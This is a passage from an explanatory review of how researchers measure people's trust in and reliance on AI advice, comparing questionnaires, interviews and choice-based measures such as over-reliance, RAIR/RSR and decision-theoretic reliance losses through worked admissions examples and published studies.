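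Asking a single question about trust takes seconds and barely interrupts the participant. But a researcher can't calculate Cronbach's alpha from one question, or tell whether the participant was thinking of the AI's accuracy, its maker's motives or the risk of following it. Wischnewski and colleagues consider these improvised questions less reliable, though they note that researchers often back them up with data on behaviour.

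Calibration requires comparing a rating with the system's performance, which isn't straightforward either. If the hiring system is right in 80% of cases, it isn't clear whether a recruiter should rate it 3, 4 or 5 out of 5. Researchers usually compare ratings of a better and a worse system instead, and call trust calibrated if the better one scores higher. Wischnewski and colleagues object that people could rank the two correctly while trusting both far too much.

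Interviews can explain puzzling trust ratings. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* used AI heavily despite trusting it little. They told interviewers that it made things up, reasoned shallowly and was weak at mathematics. A low score would not have shown which of these worried them. Vereschak and colleagues recommend two further techniques from research on trust between people. In the critical incident technique, an interviewer asks about a particular event, such as the day a recruiter stopped following the hiring system. In a repertory grid, people say whether two things are alike in how they relate to trust, and why. Someone might pair face-to-face contact with a long contract because both show commitment. The method brings out people's own ideas of trust with little prompting from the interviewer.

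Of the 34 papers in the survey with qualitative studies, only 4 made trust their central topic, and only 5 of the 29 with interviews published any of their questions. Interviewees also forget things and may not know why they followed a piece of advice, so interviews are better for suggesting what matters to people than for measuring how much it matters.

Some researchers have tried to measure trust from heartbeat and sweat, which participants can't easily control. Stress tends to make the intervals between heartbeats more even and the skin more conductive, and some evidence links stress to low trust. But none of the studies in the survey that measured heartbeat or skin found a relationship with trust. Brain recordings look more promising, because trust seems to be associated with activity in the frontal and occipital areas, though the two papers that used them had not analysed this closely.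 Even a reliable measure of stress would be hard to interpret, because people can be stressed for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as a deadline.

### Whether stated trust predicts reliance

Some researchers define trust as the behaviour itself. Scharowski (2024) points out in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that Lai and Tan defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people follow the machine's prediction. Their finding that a stated accuracy of 50% raised trust is therefore about what this field usually calls reliance. According to Raees and Papangelis, other researchers call the same behaviour "demonstrated trust". Using either term means assuming that people who follow advice trust its source, which is what a comparison of ratings and choices should test.

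*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) made such a comparison using photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was correct for 18 of the 24 plates. It explained half of its answers with four photographs of similar plates, as identified by the AI, and the other half with a list of the ingredients it recognised. Participants rated the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" from 1 to 5.

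The researchers first tested the explanations on 183 people using a proxy task, a common substitute for a real decision in such tests. Participants already knew how much fat was on the plate and had to predict the AI's answer. They trusted the AI slightly more when it showed similar plates (3.55) than when it listed ingredients (3.40), and 62% said they would prefer the version with similar plates if they had to judge food themselves.

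In a second experiment, other participants judged the food themselves, and the preference reversed. The 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation rated their trust in the AI at 3.68 when it listed ingredients and 3.44 when it showed similar plates. People have to study the explanation to do a proxy task, but they can just glance at it when making a decision. A designer who relied on the ratings from the first experiment would have chosen the explanation that people trusted less in use.

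The trust ratings from the second experiment would also have been a poor guide to how accurately participants answered. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with similar plates but only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists, which they trusted more. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with both (78% and 81%). Each person saw only three AI mistakes with each kind of explanation, but the researchers repeated both experiments and found the same main results.

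Because each question had two possible answers, we can also calculate from these figures how often people followed the AI. With ingredient lists, they accepted 81% of correct advice and 52% of wrong advice, or about 74% of all advice. With similar plates, they accepted 78% of correct advice and 37% of wrong advice, or about 68% of all advice. Higher trust went with more reliance, but most of the additional advice they accepted was wrong.

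*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* also includes a small study in which 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud. This time 8 of the 11 preferred similar plates, as in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that thinking aloud made people study the explanations more carefully. However, these participants were mostly graduate students, while those in the experiments came from an online work platform, which could also explain the result. Either way, researchers can't assume that people who are thinking aloud behave as they normally would.

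Later studies have correlated ratings with choices more directly. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between reported trust and agreement with the AI, which means that differences in trust accounted for about 6% of the differences in agreement. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.425, equivalent to 18%, among 208 people who could either use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. But it also reports negative correlations within each of its three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These results are hard to reconcile because the groups did not differ significantly in trust or in how often they used the AI's verdict, so combining them should have given a negative correlation too. The 0.425 figure is weak evidence until someone explains the discrepancy.

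*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports much higher correlations, from 0.80 to 0.95. Sixty people with university degrees answered science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. They worked through 30 problems in the two-step procedure, with the AI's stated confidence shown beside its answer. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. On the next problem where they and the AI disagreed at first, people switched to the AI's answer more often if their previous rating was higher.

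These numbers can't be compared with 0.25, because the researchers first averaged all the decisions made at each level of trust. Suppose people switch 30% of the time after a low rating and 70% of the time after a high one, with equally many decisions of each kind. The two averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1, but the correlation across single decisions is only 0.4. The study shows that trust and switching rise together on average, but not that a rating can predict what a particular doctor will do next.

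Its design also favoured a close link, because participants rated their trust just before the decision that the researchers compared it with, and they knew how well the AI had done so far. Earlier studies that asked about people's general tendency to trust found that it did not predict reliance. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants rated the chatbot only at the end. They gave a chatbot that had always been wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, though it had still persuaded most of them in the last conversation. Some of them may have lowered their opinion only after learning that it had misled them again.

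*Adjust for Trust* also measured over-reliance and under-reliance. After giving higher trust ratings, people over-relied more (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and under-relied less (−0.74 to −0.90). This fits the choices about food. People who trust an AI more tend to accept more of its advice, including advice they should have rejected.

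## Measuring reliance from the choices people make

Many researchers also compare each participant's answers with the AI's, because questionnaires do not record what people do with advice. Vereschak and colleagues found measures of this kind in 25 of 66 quantitative papers. They suggest calling these "trust-related behavioral measures", because people can follow advice without trusting its source.

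Their survey swaps its own definitions of reliance and compliance when it discusses these measures. Compliance becomes the number of recommendations a person follows, and reliance becomes the number they ask for. In this second sense, an "overreliant" participant asks for advice when it costs more than it is worth, even if they then reject the advice. Later authors, including Raees and Papangelis, use "reliance" to mean following advice, but anyone comparing older studies has to check what the researchers counted.

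### Eight ways a decision can turn out

Suppose ten admissions officers each read 20 files and predict whether the applicant would finish a degree. They answer yes or no, see the AI's prediction and then give a final answer. The AI is right in 150 of these 200 decisions, and the officers' first answers are right in 130. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight combinations. The table shows how many decisions fall under each combination and how it is labeled under three views of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis distinguish.

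| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Decisions | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 103 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 2 | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 27 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
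| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 18 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 24 | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |

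The officers' final answers were right in 103 + 27 + 15 + 1 = 146 cases, or 73%, up from 65% before they saw the advice. But they would have reached 75% by accepting every prediction.

### How often people follow advice

The simplest measure is agreement:

agreement = final answers that match the advice / all decisions

The officers end up agreeing with the AI in 103 + 27 + 10 + 24 = 164 cases, or 82%. That sounds like heavy reliance, but in 127 of those cases they had already given the same answer before they saw the advice. To find out how often the advice changed their minds, a researcher has to look only at the cases where they disagreed with the AI at first:

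switching = first disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer / all first disagreements

There were 45 + 25 = 70 disagreements, and the officers switched in 27 + 10 = 37 of them, or 53%.

Numerical estimates need another measure, because people can move part of the way towards the advice. Suppose an officer expects an applicant to earn an average grade of 60, the AI predicts 80, and the officer settles on 70. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

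weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Here it is 10/20, or 0.5. An officer who ignored the AI would score 0, and one who adopted its figure would score 1. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. It also doesn't distinguish moving toward the advice from moving away from it, so an officer who reacted against the advice and went down to 50 would also score 0.5. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would leave an officer who ignored the advice without a score.

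In a yes-or-no task, the weight of advice is either 0 or 1 for each disagreement, so its average is the switching rate. Haduong and Smith mention it as a common alternative to the measures they used. Only one of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported it, probably because nearly all of the tasks had fixed categories.

Agreement, switching and the weight of advice don't take into account whether the advice was correct. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters with the example of an AI that is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person who accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations. Agreement is 70% whichever three recommendations the person rejects, but all ten final decisions are right if those three were the wrong ones, and only four are right if those three were correct.

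### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The traditional view therefore separates correct advice from wrong advice:

over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

under-reliance = correct advice rejected / all correct advice

The officers accept the AI's answer in 10 + 24 = 34 of the 50 cases where it is wrong, so over-reliance is 68%. They reject it in 18 + 2 = 20 of the 150 cases where it is correct, so under-reliance is 13%. In a yes-or-no task, these two rates and the AI's accuracy determine the accuracy of the final decisions, which here is 0.75 × 0.87 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.73.

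Vereschak and colleagues found that only 4 of the papers they surveyed broke behaviour down in this way. They recommend that all researchers do so, because a participant who rejects most of the advice may be stubborn or may have noticed that most of it is wrong. The measures don't require participants to answer before seeing the advice, so they also work when the advice appears immediately.

That convenient measure does not separate people the AI misled from people who were already wrong. In 24 of the 34 cases of over-reliance, the officer had given the same wrong answer before seeing the AI's. In only 10 cases did the AI mislead an officer who had been right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider this a serious weakness, especially ethically. They think it matters whether AI advice led someone to abandon a correct decision or whether that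 person could not have solved the case anyway.

When a task has more than two possible answers, researchers need to check whether the final answer matches the advice as well as whether it is right. Suppose the officers can admit an applicant, reject them or put them on a waiting list. An officer chooses the waiting list, the AI recommends rejection, and the right decision is to admit. If the officer stays with the waiting list, the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong. This would count as over-reliance in the table, even though the officer did not follow the advice. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review had tasks with more than two options.

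### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues restrict their measures to cases where the advice could have changed the person's answer. This requires the two-step procedure. They define a pair of rates:

RAIR = switches from a wrong first answer to correct advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

RSR = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice / all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

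The officers have a RAIR of 27/45 and an RSR of 15/25, both 60%. Some researchers combine the two kinds of disagreement in one figure:

accuracy after initial disagreement = right final answers after a first disagreement / all first disagreements

This is (27 + 15)/70, again 60%. It is an average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by how common each kind of disagreement is.

RAIR and RSR have to be read together. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, while someone who never changes an answer has the reverse. A person who decides by tossing a coin has 50% on both. None of the three can tell correct advice from wrong advice, and in each case the two rates add up to 100%. This suggests a simple check on discrimination:

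switching gap = RAIR − (100% − RSR) = RAIR + RSR − 100%

The term in brackets is how often people abandon a correct answer for wrong advice. The officers switch to correct advice 60% of the time and to wrong advice 40% of the time. This 20-point gap means they have a limited ability to judge the advice.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case where the person's first answer matched the AI's advice. If the person keeps that answer, they argue, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the person switches to a different one, they regard it as collaboration rather than reliance. In the example, this removes 130 of the 200 decisions.

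Some of those cases matter for studying explanations. Suppose an officer and the AI both wrongly predict that an applicant will drop out, but the explanation shows that the AI gave most weight to the applicant's postcode. The officer rereads the file, notices that their own reasoning was no better, and changes the answer. The explanation has helped the officer correct a mistake, as researchers hoped it would, but neither RAIR nor RSR changes. Conversely, an officer who was unsure of a wrong answer may stop thinking about it once the AI gives the same one.

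Leaving out so many decisions also makes the measures less precise. If the 25 decisions behind the officers' RSR were independent, its standard error would be about 10 points. Scores for individual participants are much less precise. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, each person judged 16 hotel reviews and received wrong advice on eight. People were right about 55% of the time on their own, so a typical participant's first answer was correct on only about four of those eight, and a single decision could move their RSR by 25 points.

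RAIR is also calculated on different cases for people with different levels of skill. A very good officer gets only the hardest files wrong at first, while a beginner gets some easy ones wrong too. The beginner may find it easier to recognise correct advice on the easy files, and so could have a higher RAIR than the expert.

Schemmer and colleagues call the pair of rates "appropriateness of reliance." They reserve "appropriate reliance" for cases where the person with the AI performs better than either would alone, which other researchers call complementary performance. The officers don't meet this stricter standard, because their 73% is below the AI's 75%. People can rarely reach 100% on both RAIR and RSR, because some AI errors have no pattern that a person could learn to detect.

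### The dominance view

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, ask how strongly AI influences people, for better or worse. The harmful influence is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine when it is wrong. They call the helpful influence algorithm appreciation. They illustrate their measures with four medical case studies, where AI advice can lead a doctor to avoid a mistake or make one.

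Unlike the appropriateness view, this one has a label for each of the eight combinations. "Over-reliance" here means only that the person switched to the AI's answer, and "under-reliance" means that they left an answer they had shared with it. An added adjective, such as "beneficial", shows whether the final answer was right. Giving up a wrong answer for correct advice is therefore "beneficial over-reliance", although most researchers would call it appropriate reliance.

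The word "beneficial" describes the outcome, not the AI's contribution to it. When the officer and the AI are both right from the start, the label is "beneficial reliance", even though the officer might have given the same final answer without advice. Of the 146 right answers in the example, 103 are of this kind. To find out how many of those 103 the AI helped to secure, researchers would need a comparison group that reconsidered its answers without advice.

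The same research group has since developed more measures of influence. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) look beyond whether people agree with the AI and find differences that agreement scores had not shown. The AI had the most influence on decisions about X-rays, while people judging MRI scans held on to their first answers so strongly that the AI had less chance to help them.

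### What researchers measure in practice

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for research published since 2018 and found 729 results. They kept the 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's choices and excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. Ten of the 22 used the traditional view, two used the dominance view, and ten used the appropriateness view, which dates only from 2023.

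Sixteen of the experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions. Eight reported agreement, eight reported switching, and five reported accuracy after initial disagreement. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight of those also measured under-reliance. A fall in over-reliance is hard to interpret without the other measure, because a new design can cause it just by making people reject more advice, whether correct or incorrect. Researchers who used the appropriateness view more often measured both sides. Ten experiments reported RAIR, and nine of those also reported RSR.

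Researchers calculate even "over-reliance" in different ways. By the traditional definition, the officers' rate is 34/50, or 68%. Schemmer and colleagues use the word only for switching from a correct answer to wrong advice, which gives 10/25, or 40%. Raees and Papangelis use the traditional definition in the body of their review, but in their appendix they divide those 10 switches by all 70 disagreements, which gives 14%. A reader who saw 68% in one paper and 14% in another might think the second group was far more careful, although both figures describe the same decisions.

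This makes it hard to combine results across studies. Raees and Papangelis count seven experiments with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect. The causes they list include both features of the situation, such as a difficult task or a poor first impression of the AI, and deliberate attempts to help people. The effects also come from different measures, so some of the disagreement may be due to how reliance was calculated.

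Raees and Papangelis want researchers to settle on shared measures and to test them on more realistic tasks. Most existing measures assume that each piece of advice is either right or wrong and that a person either accepts or rejects it. If an AI drafts a reference letter and a teacher keeps half of it, the teacher has neither fully accepted nor fully rejected the draft, and there may be no single correct letter to compare it with.

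### When accuracy rises but judgement does not

Now suppose the officers see an explanation with each piece of advice. They switch from a wrong answer to the correct advice in 36 of 45 cases instead of 27, and they keep a correct answer despite wrong advice in 10 of 25 cases instead of 15. Everything else stays the same.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 73% | 75% |
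| Agreement | 82% | 89% |
| Switching | 53% | 73% |
| Over-reliance | 68% | 78% |
| Under-reliance | 13% | 7% |
| RAIR | 60% | 80% |
| RSR | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 60% | 66% |
| Switching gap | 20 points | 20 points |

With explanations, the officers are 20 points more likely to switch to the AI's advice whether it is correct or wrong, so the gap between how often they switch to correct and to wrong advice is no wider than before. Accuracy improves, and a researcher who looked only at that would conclude that the explanations had helped. Under-reliance and RAIR also improve, but over-reliance and RSR get worse.

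Accuracy still rises because the AI is right more often than the officers. When the two disagree, the AI is right in 45 cases and the officer in 25. Another 20% of each group switching means nine more right answers and five more wrong ones, a net gain of four in 200. For yes-or-no decisions where switching to correct and to wrong advice increases equally, the rule is:

change in accuracy = increase in switching × (AI's accuracy − accuracy of first answers)

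Here that is 0.20 × (75% − 65%), or 2 points. If the AI had been right only 55% of the time, explanations with the same effect on the officers would have lowered their accuracy by 2 points. An experimenter could therefore make the same explanation look helpful or harmful by choosing a better or worse AI. The officers could also have reached 75% by accepting all of the advice, without reading any explanations.

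Schoeffer and colleagues offer a way to separate how much people rely on an AI from how well they choose when to rely on it, even when the researcher has no first answers. They work out how accurate someone would be who accepted the same share of advice but could not tell good advice from bad:

expected accuracy = A × P + (1 − A) × (1 − P)

A is the share of advice the person accepts, and P is the AI's accuracy. The officers' expected accuracy is 66% without explanations and 69.5% with them. Their actual accuracy is higher than expected by 7 points without explanations, but by only 5.5 points with them. On this comparison, the officers are slightly worse at choosing which advice to accept when they have explanations.

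Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a quality score, which runs from 0 for the lowest accuracy possible at a given level of agreement to 1 for the highest. For people who accept a larger share of advice than is correct, the score equals the share of their rejections that were justified. Without explanations, 16 of the officers' 36 rejections are justified, and with explanations, 11 of 22 are. Their score therefore rises from 0.44 to 0.50, but they catch 11 of the AI's errors instead of 16. A few well-chosen rejections can produce a good score even when people miss most of the errors.

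The switching gap is also an imperfect test, because its result depends a little on the scale. Many researchers analyse yes-or-no choices with models that compare odds. The odds of switching to correct advice rise from 1.5 to 4, or 2.7 times, and the odds of switching to wrong advice rise from 0.67 to 1.5, or 2.3 times. Discrimination therefore improves slightly on the odds scale, though there are too few disagreements to distinguish the difference from chance. Reliance clearly increases on any of these scales, but the change in discrimination is small and its direction depends on the measure. Researchers should therefore report what people did with correct and with wrong advice separately before combining the two in a single score.

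Published experiments show similar patterns. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 points in two comparisons, without significantly improving discrimination. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than those whose explanations only listed important features, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. The confidence intervals are wide (0.3% to 32.9% for the gain in RAIR and 1.0% to 24.6% for the loss in RSR), so it is unclear which effect was larger.

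Schemmer and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half of them saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI. RAIR was 30% without highlighting and 39% with it (p = .05). RSR was 72% without highlighting and 69% with it, which was not a significant difference. They concluded that the highlighting had not simply made people rely more on the AI, because that would have lowered RSR significantly too.

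The evidence from the switching gap is less certain. Without highlighting, participants switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR in this group as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants rejected correct advice almost as often. With highlighting, the gap grew from 1.5 to 8.3 points. This may be a real improvement in discrimination, but the increase of about 7 points has a standard error of about 6 if RAIR and RSR vary independently. The change in RAIR was significant and the change in RSR was not, but that alone does not show that the two changes differ.

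Haduong and Smith later used the same collection of reviews, the same kind of highlighting and a similar interface with 302 people. Under their ordinary payment scheme, RAIR was lower with highlighting, whereas Schemmer and colleagues had found it was higher. However, Haduong and Smith found no clear effect of explanations on RAIR in their statistical model.

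## Comparing people's reliance with the best they could have done

Suppose an AI predicts whether school leavers will finish a degree and is right nine times in ten. It predicts that one applicant will finish. The admissions officer has a hunch that the applicant will drop out but can't find anything in the file to support it, so the officer follows the advice. The student then drops out. Over-reliance and RSR both count this decision as a mistake, although it was sensible and the officer should do the same next time.

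Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) call this kind of scoring "outcome-graded reliance". They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to fail. They also imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, a lender could score perfectly only by following the advice for one and overriding it for the other, with no basis for choosing which.

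They prefer "strategy-graded reliance", which counts reliance as appropriate when people follow the AI wherever they can expect it to do better than they would. A person who is right 60% of the time and unsure of an answer should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasions when it is wrong. What people can expect depends on what they know. Someone who knows only the AI's overall record can do no better than to always follow it or always ignore it. Experienced photographers know when automatic exposure tends to fail, so they leave it on for most pictures and override it in snow.

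### Two ways to lose right answers

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a calculation. They treat each decision as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's, so only disagreements matter. Their "reliance level" is the switching rate, or how often the person switches to the AI's answer when the two disagree. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same file and both answers, knows how often each is right in such cases, and picks the one that is right more often.

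In the example of 200 decisions, the officers and the AI initially disagreed on 70. Suppose 40 of these files came from school leavers and 30 from mature students, and that the AI had few records of mature students to learn from. The officers can see from each file which kind of applicant they have.

| Applicants | Disagreements | AI right | Officer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| School leavers | 40 | 35 | 5 |
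| Mature students | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The calculation needs four scores, given here as right answers out of 70:

- **Rational baseline: 45.** This is the better of always following the AI (45) and never following it (25).
- **Rational benchmark: 55.** The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on school leavers and the officer on mature students, which gives 35 + 20.
- **Benchmark at the officers' reliance level: 52.75.** The officers took the AI's answer 37 times. An ideal decision-maker who had to do the same would use all 37 on school leavers and keep the officer's answer in the other three cases. The expected score is 37 × 35/40 + 3 × 5/40 + 20.
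- **Observed score: 42.** The officers switched to correct advice 27 times and kept a correct answer 15 times.

Guo and colleagues measure losses against the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers. Here that is 55 − 45 = 10 right answers.

reliance loss = (benchmark − benchmark at the observed reliance level) / possible gain = (55 − 52.75)/10 = 0.225

discrimination loss = (benchmark at the observed reliance level − observed score) / possible gain = (52.75 − 42)/10 = 1.075

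The losses add up to 1.3, which means that the officers missed the whole possible gain and also finished three answers below the baseline. Most of the loss came from accepting the wrong pieces of advice, not from accepting too few or too many. (The calculation leaves out the three cases in which officers abandoned an answer they shared with the AI, which cost them one more right answer overall.)

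This helps to explain why the same experiment can suggest both too little and too much reliance on AI advice. People with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests under-reliance, but in some of these experiments most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests over-reliance. The officers fit both descriptions, with 73% accuracy against the AI's 75%, but over-reliance of 68% and under-reliance of only 13%. By Guo and colleagues' definition, they under-rely slightly, because they switch in 53% of disagreements and the ideal decision-maker switches in 57%. Switching at the ideal rate would gain them about two correct answers, while choosing better which advice to accept would gain them almost eleven.

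The ideal decision-maker would also score badly on the traditional measure. An officer who follows the best rule accepts wrong advice about five school leavers and shares the AI's wrong answer in another 25 cases. Together these are 30 of the 50 pieces of wrong advice, or 60% over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues compare scores rather than reliance levels because a large difference in reliance can have very little effect on the score. If the officer and the AI were equally likely to be right in every disagreement, always switching and never switching would give the same expected score. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also measures the value of advice by how much an ideal user could gain from it. By that standard, advice never has negative value, because an ideal user can ignore it. Real people can still do worse with advice than without it if they give it too much weight.

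### Why the losses and the switching rates can disagree

When the officers saw explanations, they switched to correct advice 36 times and to wrong advice 15 times. The switching gap stayed at 20 points, but the discrimination loss fell by half.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 53% | 73% |
| Observed score | 42 | 46 |
| Benchmark at that reliance level | 52.75 | 51.33 |
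| Reliance loss | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.08 | 0.53 |
| Switching gap | 20 points | 20 points |

The lower discrimination loss is not evidence that the explanations helped the officers recognise bad advice. Someone who switched as often as the officers did, but at random, would get 35.6 answers right without explanations and 39.6 with them, and the officers beat that score by 6.4 both times. Their loss fell because the ideal decision-maker would beat random switching by 17.2 at the lower reliance level but by only 11.8 at the higher one. People who accept more advice have fewer chances to reject the wrong pieces, so choosing badly lowers their score less. Someone who accepts all the advice has no discrimination loss, even if they haven't read the files.

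Discrimination loss therefore measures how many more answers people would get right if they relied on the advice just as often but chose better when to do so. The switching gap is meant to measure how well people can tell correct advice from wrong advice, which discrimination loss doesn't measure. A researcher who wants to know whether an explanation improved people's judgement should report both.

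Guo and colleagues recalculated the results of three earlier experiments. In one from 2021, Bansal and colleagues gave people law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations made no significant difference, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from poor discrimination, so simply persuading people to rely less on the AI would hardly have helped.

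Another was Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, in which the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from the human answers. People who read the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of important words. Guo and colleagues think the accuracy figure helped people recognise when the AI was more likely to be right than they were, but this is doubtful because the figure was the same for every review. The people who read it also accepted the most advice, which can reduce discrimination loss by itself.

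In the third experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than people who saw it immediately. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on classifying images and similarly found that answering first brought the share of advice people accepted closer to the AI's accuracy but made people's decisions less accurate. If these results hold more widely, answering first changes how much people rely on advice without helping them choose when to rely on it.

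*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows both kinds of loss in a larger collection of data, combining ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions in areas from skin cancer to fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people initially disagreed with it, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was correct and 20% of those where it was wrong. In every 100 cases, the AI correctly contradicted the person in about 21 and wrongly in about 13. People ended up right in about 17 or 18 of these 34 disagreements, while always following the AI would have made them right in 21.

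Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement between the first person and the AI. This was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. That gap of 18 points is only slightly larger than the 14-point gap when people received advice, so most of the gain came from siding with the AI more often. The method also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

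*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) gives a way to identify what people overlooked, which none of these figures shows. The method calculates how much a rational decision-maker could gain by adding one piece of information to the decisions people have already made. If adding the applicant's age to the officers' final answers would make those answers much more accurate, the officers had not made full use of it.

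### How the amount of reliance limits accuracy

Guo and colleagues' method needs to know how often the AI is right in different kinds of case. Schoeffer and colleagues need only the AI's overall accuracy, P, and the share of all advice that people accept, A. For yes-or-no decisions, these set the limits of final accuracy:

lowest accuracy = |A + P − 100%|

highest accuracy = 100% − |A − P|

The officers accept 82% of advice from an AI that is right 75% of the time, so their accuracy must be between 57% and 93%. They could reach 100% only by accepting exactly 75% of the advice and rejecting every error. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore call an acceptance rate above the AI's accuracy over-reliance and a rate below it under-reliance. Those labels suit people who can spot every error, but the officers' best rule would count as over-reliance. Under that rule they would accept the advice in 170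 of the 200 cases, or 85%: the 130 where they and the AI give the same answer and 40 more where they should switch to the AI's answer.

People who reject too much of an AI's advice cannot do better than the AI, while people who accept nearly all of it still can, by rejecting a few errors. To do better, people have to reject more wrong advice than correct advice. If the AI makes 50 errors in 200 decisions, at most 50 rejections can be justified, so anyone who rejects 100 or more pieces of advice cannot beat it. In general, people need to accept more than 2P − 100% of the advice, where P is the AI's accuracy. In this example P is 75%, so they need to accept more than 50%.

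People can also be more accurate than the AI by luck. If an AI is right in seven of ten cases and someone accepts seven of its ten recommendations at random, they have an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI. This chance shrinks as the AI improves, but small experiments with a mediocre AI can easily make worthless oversight look useful.

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows a more typical result. Participants judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, and overrode 30.5% of its advice. With that many overrides, they could have reached 94.5% accuracy. They reached only 64%, because they overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%. This was better than the 60% expected from overriding the same share of advice at random, but much worse than the 75% they would have reached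 by accepting all of it.

### When the advice is right 95% of the time

As an AI gets better, its errors become harder to study and overriding it becomes riskier.

| | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice in 200 decisions | 50 | 10 |
| Advice people must accept to have any chance of beating the AI | More than 50% | More than 90% |
| Right answers lost, on average, by ten random overrides | 5 | 9 |
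| Odds that a piece of advice is right | 3 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

In the example, the officers' first answers were right in half of the cases where the AI was wrong. If the AI made ten errors instead of 50, the researchers would have five decisions for calculating RSR. If these were independent and RSR was 60%, its standard error would be 22 points instead of 10, and the researchers would need 1,000 decisions to be as precise as before. They could select more of the AI's errors for the experiment, but then participants would work with a less accurate AI than the one the college would use.

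Officers also need stronger evidence to justify overriding the better AI. Suppose a school reference is missing from 60% of the files where the AI is wrong and from 10% of those where it is right. Officers who override the AI whenever the reference is missing catch 30 of the weaker AI's 50 errors and reject 15 correct predictions, which raises accuracy from 75% to 82.5%. With the better AI, they catch 6 of its 10 errors but reject 19 correct predictions, and accuracy falls from 95% to 88.5%.

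The officers are equally good at spotting errors in both cases. Over-reliance is 40% in both, and would rise to 100% if they ignored the sign. With the better AI, they should ignore it if all mistakes are equally serious. Overriding that AI because of one sign alone reduces mistakes only if the sign is more than 19 times as common among the AI's errors as among its correct predictions, compared with 3 times for the weaker AI.

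### Whether researchers can know the best decision

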